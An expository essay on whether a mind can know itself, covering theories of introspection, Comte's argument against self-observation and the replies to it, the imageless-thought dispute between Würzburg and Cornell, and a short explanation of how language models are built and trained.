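# Can a mind understand itself? Reductionism, self-reflection and the limits of introspection

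## What it means for a mind to know itself

In philosophy, self-knowledge is knowledge of one's own mental states, such as feelings, thoughts, beliefs and desires. Introspection is the traditional name for the way people acquire it. Most philosophers since Descartes have thought that this knowledge differs markedly from knowledge of the outside world, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), they agree on little about how it differs, and a minority of philosophers see hardly any difference. The dispute matters in practice because pollsters and doctors rely on what people say about their own opinions and pain, and usually have no better source.

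Reflection is broader than introspection because it covers any reasoning about one's own reasoning, by whatever means. Someone reflects without introspecting when she reads a psychology textbook, or studies a scan of her own brain, to find out how she makes decisions.

### One choice, three questions

Suppose Anna has rented a flat and a friend asks why she chose it. "The light in the kitchen," she says. This exchange raises three questions that people often treat as one.

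A mind can plainly represent itself in a modest sense, since Anna has just described a preference of her own. A system's representation of itself is called a self-model, and it may be partial, simplified or wrong. The doubts concern more ambitious feats, such as forming a complete self-model or observing one's own thinking as it happens. The French philosopher Auguste Comte declared the latter impossible in 1830.

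Reductionism is the view that physics and biology can explain Anna's mind, including her liking for the light and the way the light looks to her. It holds that physical facts fully explain mental facts, or that mental facts are nothing more than physical facts.

Anna's explanation may not be true. Perhaps she saw four flats in the rain and the fifth on a sunny afternoon after a good lunch, and would have taken any flat she saw that day. Then her answer is false, though she gives it sincerely and fluently. Psychologists call such an account confabulation when it does not come from the states or reasons it describes.

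The answers to these questions can differ. Neuroscientists might trace Anna's choice cell by cell, which would support reductionism, and find that the kitchen played no part. If Anna had an immaterial soul, reductionism would be false, but she might still be right about the kitchen. Even a false answer would be a representation of herself. So bad introspection is no evidence against physical explanation, and a good physical theory of the mind would not make people's reports about their own minds reliable. The questions are connected when someone argues from how a state seems to its owner to what the state is. "Pain does not seem like a brain process, so it isn't one" is an argument about physical explanation with an unstated premise that introspection is accurate.

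### What counts as introspecting

Most philosophers would call a process introspective only if it meets three minimal conditions, listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010). It must aim at judgements about mental states, it must do so only for one's own mind, and those states must be present or only just past. Seeing in a mirror that one is angry does not qualify, because a mirror can show other people's anger just as well. If Anna remarks a week after signing on why she took the flat, that fails the third condition, although everyday speech would call it introspective. Her remark that she likes the kitchen now might qualify, because it is about a present state.

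Philosophers disagree about whether introspection must meet three further requirements. The first is directness, which excludes conclusions drawn from evidence about the world, such as inferring that one is having a visual experience of a car because there is a car in the road. The second is detection, which requires the state to exist independently of the judgement about it. Someone who says silently "I am saying to myself: haecceities of applesauce" says something true about her own mind, and knows it, but she has created the state by saying the sentence rather than detected it. The third is effort, which requires a special act of turning to one's own mind, so constant background monitoring does not count. Most theories presented as accounts of introspection respect at least two of these requirements.

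A person can also know different things about a mental state. Anna can know that she wants the flat, which is knowledge of an attitude. She can know what it is like to stand in its kitchen in the morning, which is knowledge of an experience. The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues that people grasp their experiences both by labelling them, which gives crude but lasting knowledge, and by directing attention to them, which gives far more detailed knowledge that nobody can put into words or retain. Anna can also know, or think she knows, what caused her to want the flat. No major philosopher now credits people with perfect knowledge of such causes, and psychologists have documented many mistakes about them. Those mistakes cast little doubt on people's knowledge of their attitudes. In fact, many of the experimenters who found the mistakes took participants' word for what their attitudes were.

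### How people might know their own minds

The most deflationary theory is that people know themselves much as they know their neighbours, by inference from evidence. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle suggested in 1949 that the main difference is that each of us is always around to observe our own behaviour. More recent versions are subtler. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik points out that children learn to attribute a past false belief to themselves no earlier than they learn to attribute one to somebody else, which would be odd if they could observe their own minds directly. Krista Lawlor describes a woman who hears the words "have another" in her head as she stands by her son's crib, and who has to work out whether this is a longing for a second child or an idle daydream. The inferential theory fits such cases well but fits pain badly, and even Ryle allowed for twinges, tickles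 and silent soliloquies that no one else could observe.

Theorists of inner detection liken introspection to perception. Locke called it something very like an "internal Sense", and David Armstrong described a process by which the brain scans itself. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich propose that the mind copies the content of a desire, such as "my father flies to Hong Kong on Sunday", puts "I desire that" in front of it, and stores the result as a belief. Alvin Goldman objected that copying the content does not explain how the mechanism tells a desire from a belief. Sydney Shoemaker objected that detectors can break, so if people detected their beliefs, a perfectly rational person could lose the capacity altogether and would then be liable to say things like "it's raining but I don't believe that it is". He thought that no rational person could be in that condition. Amy Kind replied that even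 if all rational people know their own beliefs, they may know them by detection.

On a containment theory, a judgement about one's own mental state contains that state, so no separate mechanism is needed to detect it. Judging "I am thinking of a banana" involves thinking of a banana, so the judgement cannot be false. Tyler Burge developed this idea for thoughts about thoughts. The guarantee is limited, covering "I am thinking about the kitchen" but not "I have wanted to move since the spring". Other philosophers extend the idea to experience, so that the judgement that one is seeing red has the experience of red as a part. Critics doubt that a judgement, which consists of concepts, can contain experience. David Chalmers, who defends the extension, concedes that such a judgement lasts no longer than the experience.

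The fourth approach sends attention outward. Gareth Evans observed that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about world affairs and not about yourself. Philosophers call this transparency, because one looks through the belief to the world. Alex Byrne turns it into a rule of inference:

from *p*, conclude "I believe that *p*".

The inference from *p* to "I believe that *p*" is logically invalid, since plenty of things are true without anyone believing them. But a person who reasons from *p* already believes *p*, so the conclusion is true even when *p* is false. Nishi Shah and David Velleman objected that considering a question can create a belief. Anna may have had no view about next year's rents until her friend asked, in which case thinking about rents gives her a new belief instead of revealing one she already had. Critics also doubt that a similar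 rule works well for desires.

Some philosophers add that people often make up their minds, or simply express them, and so speak truly about themselves without looking inward. More than one of these theories is probably right. Eric Schwitzgebel compares introspecting to taking in a poster at a conference, because people do both with whatever capacities suit the occasion rather than with a single faculty.

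### How good the access is

Privileged access to one's own mental states means, at a minimum, being better placed than anyone else to know about them. Philosophers have often claimed much more, including infallibility and self-intimation. A person is infallible about a kind of state if, necessarily, she is in it whenever she judges that she is. A state is self-intimating if, necessarily, whenever a person is in it, she judges that she is. Either can hold without the other. An infallible person might overlook some of her states, and a person whose states were all self-intimating might also judge that she was in states she was not in. Infallibility also differs from incorrigibility, which means only that no one else could show her to be wrong.

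Neither of the strong claims holds for mental states in general. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kate's therapist mistakenly tells her that she distrusts her mother, and she believes him. She is wrong about her own attitude and unaware that she trusts her mother. A defender of infallibility can answer that Kate relied on someone else's word, and can restrict the claim to judgements people reach by introspection.

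The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* retells a harder case from the philosopher Paul Churchland. Interrogators press a hot iron to a spy's back nineteen times, then secretly use an ice cube the twentieth time. Churchland expects the spy to think, for a moment, that he is in pain. That is plausible, but it does not quite prove that the spy can be wrong about being in pain, because his dread might have produced a moment of real pain. Armstrong argued against self-intimation with the example of a long-distance truck driver who "comes to" and realises that he has been driving for miles without being aware of what he was doing. The driver must have seen the road, but the two sides dispute whether he saw it consciously.

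These examples are compatible with a more modest privilege, which Crispin Wright compared to having one's turn with a kaleidoscope. The person looking is the natural one to ask about the colours, but may be dazzled, confused or colour-blind without knowing it. Wright himself thought that people's authority about their own minds must amount to more than this. The comparison still suits the detection theory, because any causal process leading from a state to a judgement about it can go wrong, for example after a stroke. Only containment supports infallibility, and it covers a narrow class of judgements.

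It is hard to measure how well a mind can access its own states. Goldman calls this the problem of calibration. A brain scan can serve as a test for pain only because researchers first matched scans with what people said about their pains, so any errors in those reports carry over to the test. Researchers can check reports against one another and against behaviour, but they have no agreed way to weigh the results. It is easier to test whether people know the causes of their choices, since an experimenter can vary a cause and see whether people mention it.

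### Reductionism and its rivals

Physicalism is the thesis that everything is physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) introduces it with an image from the philosopher David Lewis. A dot-matrix picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of dots and blank spaces, and two pictures can differ in symmetry only if their dots differ somewhere. Physicalists hold that minds depend on the physical in the same way, so a world that matched ours in every physical respect could not differ from it mentally. This relation is called supervenience. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind*, it became popular in the philosophy of mind through Donald Davidson's essay *Mental Events* (1970).

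Supervenience alone is probably too weak to define physicalism, because a dualist could hold that mental properties are something extra but necessarily tied to physical ones. The identity theory makes the stronger claim that each mental property is a physical property. This may be too strong, since creatures with very different bodies could presumably share a mental state such as fear. Non-reductive physicalists therefore hold that minds depend wholly on the physical, but that mental properties do not match physical ones one for one. They are still reductionists in the broad sense, which requires only that mental facts be nothing over and above physical facts, though they reject the label in several narrower senses. Substance dualists believe in non-physical minds, while property dualists accept that a person is a physical thing but think that she has some properties wholly distinct from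 physical ones.

Theories of introspection bear on the debate over dualism because most of the leading arguments for dualism start from the claim that people know their own minds in a crucially different way from how they know physical things. If introspection detects mental states much as sight detects objects, those arguments lose that premise.

### What a language model is

Philosophers developed these definitions for people, but researchers now ask language models questions about self-knowledge too. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a computational system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In the book's example, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To generate text, a program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the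 model again on the longer text. The model actually works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

A large language model is a neural network made of many layers of simple units that pass numbers from one layer to the next. The weights are the strengths of the connections between units. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion adjustable numbers, most of them weights. As each token passes through the layers, the network computes a new set of numbers, called activations, at every layer. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. As Jurafsky and Martin note, a prompt changes only the context and the activations. So if a model has present states of the kind that introspection requires, the activations are the natural place to look for them.

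Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, they have the network predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. In post-training, they shape the behaviour of the resulting base model by training it on instructions paired with suitable responses and by reinforcement learning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. The reward may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Developers also train "reasoning systems" to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer.

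This training is enough for a model to produce convincing explanations without any access to its own states. The pretraining text is full of people explaining their choices, and post-training can reward the explanations people like. A model that recommends a flat and is asked why could answer "the light in the kitchen" purely from patterns in how people talk about flats. Engineers with access to the weights can record every number that went into the answer, but they are still far from being able to interpret most of those numbers as reasons.

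## Comte's argument that no one can observe himself thinking

Auguste Comte founded positivism, the doctrine that science should look for laws connecting observable facts and give up the search for ultimate causes. In 1830 he published the first volume of his *Cours de philosophie positive*, a survey of the sciences that excluded psychology. Some philosophers claimed to study the intellect by "internal" observation, which they ranked alongside the external observation of the natural sciences. Comte replied that nobody can observe his own thinking. The American psychologist William James reprinted the passage in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) and called it "almost classical" because others had quoted it so often.

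### Two arguments in one

Some people had explained vision by saying that light paints pictures on the retina. Physiologists objected that another eye would then have to look at the pictures. Comte thought this objection even stronger against a mind that watches itself. "The thinker cannot divide himself into two," he wrote, with one half reasoning while the other half looks on. In steps:

1. Observation requires an observing organ distinct from the organ it observes.
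2. When a man tries to observe his own reasoning, one organ would have to do both jobs.
3. So he cannot observe his own reasoning while it is going on.

Comte mixed this argument with another about attention. The advocates of internal observation told people to shut out sensation and above all to avoid intellectual work, since even a simple sum would distract them from observing. Comte objected that a man who reaches this state of "intellectual slumber" has nothing left to observe. Reasoning takes up the attention he would need to observe it, so he can observe only once he has stopped reasoning.

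Comte's remarks on emotion show that these arguments are separate. He granted that a man can observe his own passions, because he believed the passions have their own organs. He still expected little from such observation, since a man feeling a strong passion is in no condition to observe anything. He therefore used only the argument from interference for passions such as anger, but used both arguments for reasoning.

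The two arguments also differ in strength. If the argument from identity is sound, no amount of training will enable someone to observe himself thinking. Interference comes in degrees, so paying only slight attention to a thought might not disturb it much.

Comte also argued that after two thousand years, the metaphysicians who practised internal observation had not agreed on a single proposition. This is better evidence that people observe their minds badly than that they cannot observe them. He recommended studying the brain and how the human mind has proceeded in the sciences, where it has left a public record.

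### Mill: divided attention and fresh memory

John Stuart Mill, in *Auguste Comte and Positivism* (1865), admired most of the *Cours* but thought its argument against self-observation was an obvious fallacy. The first of his two replies was that people can attend to several impressions at once, for which he cited the philosophers Cardaillac and William Hamilton. Dividing attention weakens it, and Mill admitted that this is a special difficulty for psychology, "but a difficulty is not an impossibility".

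This is right as far as it goes. But following two conversations at once shows only that a person can attend to two things, and her reasoning might still change when she watches it.

Mill also replied that people can study a thought through memory, a moment after having it. Someone who has just worked out 17 × 6 may recall that she did 10 × 6, then 7 × 6, and added the results. This avoids both of Comte's arguments, because one organ can do two jobs in turn, and attention cannot disturb a calculation that is already over. But it does not refute Comte's literal conclusion, which was only that people cannot observe their reasoning while it happens.

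Mill did not think he had conceded even that. He insisted that people know their own reasoning directly, at the time or just after, rather than working it out from its results as a sleepwalker would have to. He concluded that "whatever we are directly aware of, we can directly observe." Much of the later dispute is about whether that claim is true.

Mill's case against Comte's alternative was stronger. He argued that to interpret the signs of other people's thoughts, one must first have learned from one's own case what the signs mean. And nobody can match mental functions to parts of the brain by observing only the brain. Comte hoped to build a science of the mind on phrenology, which assigned mental faculties to separate organs in the brain. He rejected most of the phrenologists' particular organs but, by Mill's account, kept a division of the intellect between organs of meditation and organs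 of observation. If meditating and observing have different organs, the second premise of Comte's argument looks false on his own view of the brain.

Robert Scharff (1995) argues in *Mill versus Comte on Interior Observation* that Comte was attacking a spurious metaphysical procedure modelled on Descartes's meditations, and that Mill mistook this for an attack on the ordinary empirical practice that psychologists later called introspection. Scharff may well be right about what Comte meant to refute, and his reading would explain why Comte mocked the advice to empty the mind first. But Comte's premises are about organs and observers in general, so if they were true, they would rule out watching oneself do a sum as well as Cartesian meditation.

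### Brentano: awareness without observation

In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), the philosopher Franz Brentano agreed with Comte that nobody can observe his own present mental acts. Anyone who tries to observe his own rage finds that it has already cooled. Brentano knew of young people who had been told that inner observation was the main source of psychology, tried hard to do it, and got only confused ideas and a headache. They decided that they had no gift for the subject, but Brentano thought they had failed because nobody can do it.

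Brentano denied that this left psychology without evidence, because he distinguished inner observation from inner perception. A woman listening to a tone attends to the tone, but she is also aware, "on the side", of hearing it. For Brentano, this awareness is part of the hearing, not a second act directed at it. If it were a second act, she would need a third to be aware of the second, and the series would either continue forever or stop at an act of which she was unaware. He rejected both outcomes.

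Brentano had earlier argued, in 1867, that people have an additional inner sense. Mark Textor reconstructs the argument in *Brentano on Consciousness*. People perceive that they see. They cannot perceive this by sight, because sight detects colour, shape and size, and seeing a green leaf is not itself green or leaf-shaped. None of the other four senses detects it either, so there must be a further sense whose objects are sensations. This theory would have answered Comte directly, because the inner sense would be an observer distinct from the sight it observes. By 1874 Brentano had dropped the theory, and so he no longer had the easiest way to deny that observer and observed are one.

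Brentano's mature view still has followers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Franz Brentano (1838-1917)*, the thesis that every mental phenomenon has a self-directed structure became a focus of debate in twentieth-century philosophy. An obvious objection is that people absorbed in what they are looking at seem unaware of looking. *Inner Perception Can Never Become Inner Observation* replies, in Brentano's spirit, that the awareness accompanying looking is easy to miss because it can never become observation. The paper finds his original arguments for that claim inadequate and looks for a better one in his account of noticing.

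If Brentano is right, Mill's principle is false, because people are directly aware of things they cannot observe. Yet the distinction also helps Mill. It is hard to see how someone could remember how she did a sum if she had not been aware of doing it, and an awareness that accompanied the sum would give her something to remember. But inner perception alone contributes little to science. As James pointed out, if having feelings were enough, "babies in the cradle would be psychologists, and infallible ones". A psychologist has to name, compare and classify her states, and Brentano agreed that the memory she uses for this can err.

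### Wundt and James: choosing the right moment

Wilhelm Wundt, who opened a laboratory for experimental psychology at Leipzig in 1879, tried to limit how much observation disturbs mental processes by choosing which ones to observe. According to his rules, which James quotes, the observer should prefer experiences that come unexpectedly, use memory as far as possible, and keep to clearly conscious states, especially voluntary acts. The observer misses obscure and involuntary processes because the effort to observe disturbs them and they seldom stay in memory.

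Wundt could do more in the laboratory, where an experimenter can sound a tone at a known moment, repeat it as often as he likes, and ask a trained observer whether it is louder than the last one. The observer is already attending to the tone, so reporting the sensation barely disturbs it. Wundt did not think the method would work for complex thinking, though later psychologists tried it against his advice. He thought it better to study complex thinking through its products, such as language, myth and custom. So he gave up direct observation of what Comte had said no one could observe, and used evidence similar to Comte's instead.

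James thought Mill was mostly right in practice, but he conceded more to Comte than Mill had. "No subjective state, whilst present, is its own object," he wrote. In his view, someone who says "I feel tired" only seems to observe her tiredness while feeling it. Her present state is saying that she feels tired, and naming the tiredness has partly weakened what she felt a moment before. James did not say how much weaker the feeling becomes, and his evidence that it weakens is itself introspective.

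In a footnote, James allowed that the practical risk is small when a feeling exists before it is named and outlasts the naming, as tiredness usually does. The steps of a quick inference do not persist in this way, and his examples of error are mostly of this finer sort. He asked who can be sure of the order of very rapid feelings, or of how much of a perceived chair comes from the eye and how much from prior knowledge. He concluded that introspection is difficult and fallible in the way that all observation is, and that the only safeguard is for later findings to correct earlier ones. On this view, the self-observation that Comte thought impossible is possible but open to ordinary error. James's conclusion also gives up Brentano's claim that people apprehend their own states with certainty, at least for any judgement a psychologist could write down.

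### Ryle: the act that always escapes

Gilbert Ryle restated the puzzle in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) without mentioning organs. Some acts are about other acts, as a review is about the writing of a book. A reviewer cannot review his own review while writing it. A second critic can criticise the review, but then nobody has criticised the second critic's work. Ryle thought that commenting on oneself works the same way, except that one person plays every part. Someone who tries to observe what she is doing observes what she was doing a moment ago, but not her present act of observing. This is why the "I" seems elusive, but Ryle saw no mystery in it, since a further comment can always cover what the last one missed.

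How much does this prove? Call the sum that Anna is doing *a*₀, her noticing that she is doing it *a*₁, her noticing of that *a*₂, and so on. Suppose that each act of noticing is about the one before. Then at any moment the latest act in the series goes unnoticed, so:

at every moment, there is some act that Anna has not noticed.

It does not follow that:

there is some act that Anna never notices.

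In a relay race, some runner has the baton at every moment, but no runner has it throughout. The regress therefore rules out only self-observation that is both complete and simultaneous. It does not rule out *a*₁ happening while *a*₀ is still going on. Comte denied that Anna could watch herself multiply from start to finish, but Ryle's regress leaves open that she could do so and miss only the watching.

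Even the modest conclusion depends on the assumption that no act is about itself, but "This sentence is in English" is a true comment on itself. Brentano thought that every conscious act includes an awareness of itself. If he was right, we are aware of all our conscious acts, even though some always go without comment. A comment that refers to itself may still leave out most of what is true of it. Whether anything can contain a complete account of itself is a question for the formal proofs about self-prediction.

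Ryle also made an objection closer to Comte's, that introspection as philosophers described it would require people to attend to two things at once. He suspected that many who claimed to introspect would begin to doubt it once they saw this. To those who insisted that they could, he replied that there must be a limit to how many things they could attend to at once, so some mental acts would go unobserved. Like James, he thought that much of what people call introspection is retrospection.

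### Armstrong: one part watches another

A woman can take her own pulse without paradox because she uses one part of her body, her fingers, to observe another, an artery. David Armstrong applied the same idea to the brain in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968). In his account, one part of the brain scans another and so produces a belief about what is going on there.

Armstrong accepted much of what Comte and Ryle had said. He wrote that a mental state cannot be aware of itself any more than a man can eat himself up. One introspection can be the object of another, but minds are finite, so the chain must end in an introspection that no one introspects. But he denied Comte's second premise, that the observer and the observed are the same organ. Both belong to the same brain, but that doesn't prevent introspection, just as belonging to the same body doesn't prevent a person from taking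 his own pulse. It would be a problem if both were the same part of the brain, but that claim needs evidence, and Comte's only evidence was a phrenological map of the brain.

This defeats the argument from identity but not the argument from interference, because scanning may use some of the capacity that reasoning needs, just as a thermometer takes a little heat from the bath it measures. How much it uses has to be found by experiment. Scanning also takes time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a detection theory naturally implies a short lapse between a state and the judgement about it, so that introspection generally concerns the immediate past. Armstrong's account therefore comes close to James's view, though for different reasons.

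Sydney Shoemaker doubted that introspection resembles perception. When someone looks at a leaf, the leaf looks green to her, but her seeing of it does not look any way to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that supporters and opponents of detection accounts have tended to agree that there are no such "introspective appearances". Their absence counts against a literal inner eye, but hardly against Armstrong's view. He thought that perceiving is essentially acquiring beliefs, and a scanner can produce beliefs without producing appearances.

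### Burge: thoughts that make themselves true

Comte assumed that knowledge is impossible when the knower and the known are one. Tyler Burge's "Individualism and Self-Knowledge" (1988) describes thoughts for which the opposite holds, such as "I am thinking of a banana". This judgement contains the thought it describes, so it cannot be wrong. For the same reason, "I am not thinking of a banana" is false whenever anyone judges it, however sincerely.

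Like the past, causes fall outside the guarantee. Judging "I am thinking of a banana because I am hungry" does not make hunger the cause. The guarantee also does not cover "I am multiplying 17 by 6", because a person who judges this must think of multiplication but need not multiply anything.

Burge's case therefore refutes only the general idea that a thought can never give knowledge of itself. Comte's example was reasoning, which takes several steps, and the judgement that one is reasoning does not contain those steps. Self-verifying thoughts would also be of little use to a psychologist. She would learn from them only that she is thinking of whatever she has just chosen to think of, but she wants to know how her thinking goes when she is not choosing her thoughts in this way.

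### Shoemaker: could a rational man be blind to his beliefs?

Shoemaker's other objection, that a detector can break, rests on a longer argument. He called a person self-blind if they had beliefs, the concept of belief and ordinary reasoning ability, but no working detector. A self-blind man could learn what he believed only the way other people do, by observing his behaviour. Shoemaker imagined a self-blind man called George and tried to show that such a man could not exist.

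George believes that it is raining. He also understands the sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". The sentence could be true, since people can fail to believe that it is raining when it is, but nobody can sensibly assert it. This is Moore's paradox, named after G. E. Moore. George is rational, so he can see that the speaker presents himself as believing that it is raining and then denies believing it. So if asked whether he believes that it is raining, George will say yes whenever he would say that it is raining. He will also see the point of telling people what he believes when they need to know it to cooperate with him. He will therefore talk and act like everyone else. Shoemaker concluded that there is then no reason to call him self-blind, and that a rational person who has a belief and the concept of belief will normally know that he has that belief, without needing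 an inner detector.

One can accept most of this and still believe in detectors. George looks at the weather and then says "I believe". If this method gives him knowledge, he is not self-blind, but he needed intelligence to discover it. The argument makes it likely that a rational person could always get to know his beliefs somehow. It does not follow that people who never think about Moore's paradox know theirs in the same way.

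Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich gave the detection theorist's fuller reply in *Mindreading* (2003). Their copying mechanism is simple and separate from the capacity to reason about other people's minds, so illness could damage either and spare the other, and they argued that it does. Some people with schizophrenia feel that someone else is controlling their thoughts or movements, yet can still work out what other people think. Nichols and Stich took these people's self-monitoring to be impaired, and thought that autistic people show the reverse pattern.

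This is evidence that self-knowledge depends on machinery that can fail, which is hard to explain on Shoemaker's view. But it is not a real-life case like George's, because a patient who complains that someone has put a thought into her head has noticed the thought and is mistaken about where it came from. Shoemaker could add that people during a psychotic episode are not the fully rational subjects he had in mind.

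## The dispute over thought without images

From 1901, a group at the University of Würzburg studied complex thinking by trained self-observation, against Wundt's advice. They reported that people often think without images. Edward Titchener, an English pupil of Wundt's who ran the psychology laboratory at Cornell, looked for such thoughts but found none.

In this dispute, "image" meant any revival of a sensation, such as a pictured face, a tune in the head, a silently spoken word or the imagined feel of a movement. Titchener thought the mind consists of sensations, images and simple feelings, so a conscious thought containing none of these would need a new kind of mental element.

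### What the Würzburg observers reported

Karl Marbe began by studying judgement, in experiments that Titchener (1909) describes in *Lectures on the Experimental Psychology of the Thought-Processes*. Marbe wanted to know what has to be added to an experience to make it a judgement. He put two objects of the same size but different weight in front of an observer, who lifted each with the same hand and turned over the one he found heavier. The choice counted as a judgement because it could be right or wrong. The observer then reported everything he had experienced since lifting the second object. To their astonishment, the observers found nothing that all their judgements had in common.

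Mayer and Orth, also in 1901, called out a word, took the first word the observer thought of in reply, and asked what the observer had experienced between the two. On hearing "metre", Mayer had a peculiar experience he could not describe, and then said "trochee". The experimenters called such states *Bewusstseinslagen*, or conscious attitudes. In 1905 Narziss Ach wrote that someone reading quickly can be aware of what the word "bell" means without picturing a bell or imagining its sound. He thought the word half-arouses many associated ideas, whose combined effect is the awareness.

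The boldest claims came from Karl Bühler in 1907. He asked his observers hard yes-or-no questions, timed the answers with a stopwatch, and had them describe what they had experienced. One question was "Can our thought apprehend the nature of thought?" Oswald Külpe, the head of the laboratory, answered yes after six seconds. He said the question had first struck him as comical, and then he had suddenly thought of Hegel's objection to Kant. He knew exactly what the objection was, but the thought had no words in it, and "there were no ideas either," meaning no images. The name "Hegel" came to him only afterwards. Bühler concluded that thoughts are mental elements in their own right.

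### What Titchener found instead

An experiment at Cornell had produced evidence against thought without images before the Würzburg work began. William Bagley used a phonograph to play sentences in which some words lacked a consonant. His observers said what they had heard and described what had gone through their minds as they understood it. When Bagley analysed their descriptions, he found only sensations and feelings. Titchener was proud of this work, but he admitted that the observers might have been unconsciously prejudiced in favour of the result.

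He also looked for imageless states in himself whenever he caught himself doubting, hesitating or trying to remember, but he found bodily sensations. He noticed that he sat differently at his typewriter when planning a lecture, answering routine letters or writing to a close friend, and that he felt different pressures in his gut and tensions in his back and legs. He thought the Würzburg observers' "attitudes" might be faint versions of these sensations.

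Titchener objected mainly to Bühler's instructions to his observers. Beginners in a laboratory who are asked to compare two noises often compare the heights from which they imagine the balls fell. Titchener called this the stimulus error, because they are judging the objects instead of their own sensations. He thought Bühler's observers made a similar mistake by reporting what their thoughts were about instead of what the thoughts were like. Bühler relied on only two of his seven observers, Külpe and Ernst Dürr, and Dürr's later remarks supported Titchener's criticism. Dürr wrote that he had often felt he was merely putting his thoughts into slightly different words, and that if this were psychological description, any layman would be introspecting whenever he exchanged thoughts with a friend.

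This is a serious objection to Bühler's method, but it does not rule out imageless thoughts. If a thought has no sensory ingredients, an observer may be able to describe it only by saying what it is about. Titchener's rule nearly requires every acceptable description to mention something sensory.

### Why neither side could refute the other

When an observer at Würzburg reported no image, Titchener could say that the observer had missed a faint one. Failing to find an image on a second look would not settle the question, because the observer could have missed it again.

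It was just as hard to prove Titchener wrong. In experiments on recognising shades of grey, he found that recognition might consist of "a quiver of the stomach". Sometimes he recognised a grey and could find nothing in his mind except the grey itself. Ach might have called this an awareness without an image. Titchener tentatively concluded that the recognition had happened in his nervous system without being conscious at all. He could therefore count an image or a bodily feeling as support for his theory, and treat the absence of both as a sign that there was nothing conscious to explain.

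He had some evidence for this kind of unconscious direction, most of it from Würzburg. Ach pointed out that a person who sees a 6 and a 2 side by side will think of 8, 4 or 3 depending on whether the task is to add, subtract or divide, usually without recalling the instruction. Titchener considered this effect of the task one of the group's real discoveries. Both sides could use it to explain orderly thinking when an observer could not find the thought that had directed it.

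Titchener proposed a test that would follow a single mind through practice to see whether full images faded into featureless attitudes. This could have shown where attitudes come from, but not whether a fully faded attitude still contained an image.

### Watson's way out

John B. Watson, who studied animal behaviour at Johns Hopkins University, thought that such disputes discredited introspection as a method. When physicists or chemists fail to reproduce a result, he wrote in *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it* (1913), they blame the apparatus or the materials. In psychology, "the attack is made upon the observer and not upon the experimental setting." He gave the controversy over imageless thought as an example in a footnote. Watson predicted that unless psychologists gave up introspection, they would still be divided over such questions in two hundred years. He wanted them to predict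 and control behaviour instead.

Watson used the deadlock more directly in a lecture at Columbia University, published as *Image and Affection in Behavior*. He called the image the "inner stronghold" of introspective psychology and saw that psychologists themselves had begun to challenge it. Robert Woodworth and Edward Thorndike doubted that thinking needed images, and others had failed to find an objective test of which kind of imagery a person had. But Watson did not side with the Würzburg school. He proposed that thinking consists mostly of tiny movements of the larynx, which need be neither images nor imageless thoughts, and he admitted that nobody yet had a method for recording them.

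Watson was right that an appeal to better training cannot settle a dispute when each side trains its own observers. But he had not shown that people cannot report their experiences. He still let human subjects say whether two lights matched, as a quick substitute for training them with rewards and punishments. And one of his reasons for distrusting images was itself an introspective report. He had once believed his own visual images were as clear as perceptions, but on closer examination he denied having any.

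### Training, temperament or words

Training probably explains part of the disagreement, since it would be a strange coincidence if people who thought in images had gathered at Cornell and people who did not had gathered at Würzburg. Expectations also influenced results within the Würzburg group. August Messer told his six observers that "judgement" meant a thought that a sentence with a subject and predicate could express, and they then reported that a relation between subject and predicate was essential to judging. Three of them had been observers in an earlier study of judgement at the same laboratory.

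People may also differ in how much imagery accompanies their thinking. Titchener said that he always had music in his head when he sat down to read or write, usually orchestral and heavy on the woodwind. When he read of a stately heroine, he saw a hand holding up a grey skirt. He warned his audience that this would seem either self-evident or "as unreal as a fairy-tale". A psychologist with such vivid imagery could easily assume that everyone else had images too, even if they hadn't noticed them.

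There is good evidence that the dispute was also partly about words. To show how imagery carries meaning, the American psychologist James Angell described his own experience of understanding a sentence, which included "a tingling sense of irradiating meaning". The British philosopher G. F. Stout, who believed in imageless thought, replied that this was exactly what he had been talking about.

Monson and Hurlburt (1993), in *A Comment to Suspend the Introspection Controversy*, extended this diagnosis to the whole dispute. They reread the published reports from both laboratories and concluded that the observers had mostly described the same phenomenon and that only the interpretations differed. According to the Brains Blog's *Imageless Thought* (2006), the Cornell side redescribed this phenomenon by saying, for example, that some observers were "unable to analyze" a thought into images and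 that others had images "too faint to describe".

This rereading is plausible, but someone with less at stake needs to check it. Russell Hurlburt had found apparently imageless thoughts with his own method, and the rereading appeared in a book defending those findings. A post on the Brains Blog described the chapter as interesting but not scholarly, and called for a fuller study. The rereading also leaves part of the disagreement unresolved. A person who says that an image was too faint to describe is still reporting one. Either she noticed something that the Würzburg observers did not, or she inferred it because she had learned that every thought has an image.

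### Catching experience with a beeper

Hurlburt's method, Descriptive Experience Sampling, is meant to avoid some of the old mistakes. A volunteer carries a beeper through an ordinary day. It sounds at random, and she notes what she was experiencing at the moment the beep began. Within 24 hours, an interviewer goes over about six of these moments with her, and they repeat the procedure on several more days. Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy*, argued that because nobody asks the volunteer to explain her experience, the method is exempt from most of the evidence against introspection, which concerns people's reports about causes.

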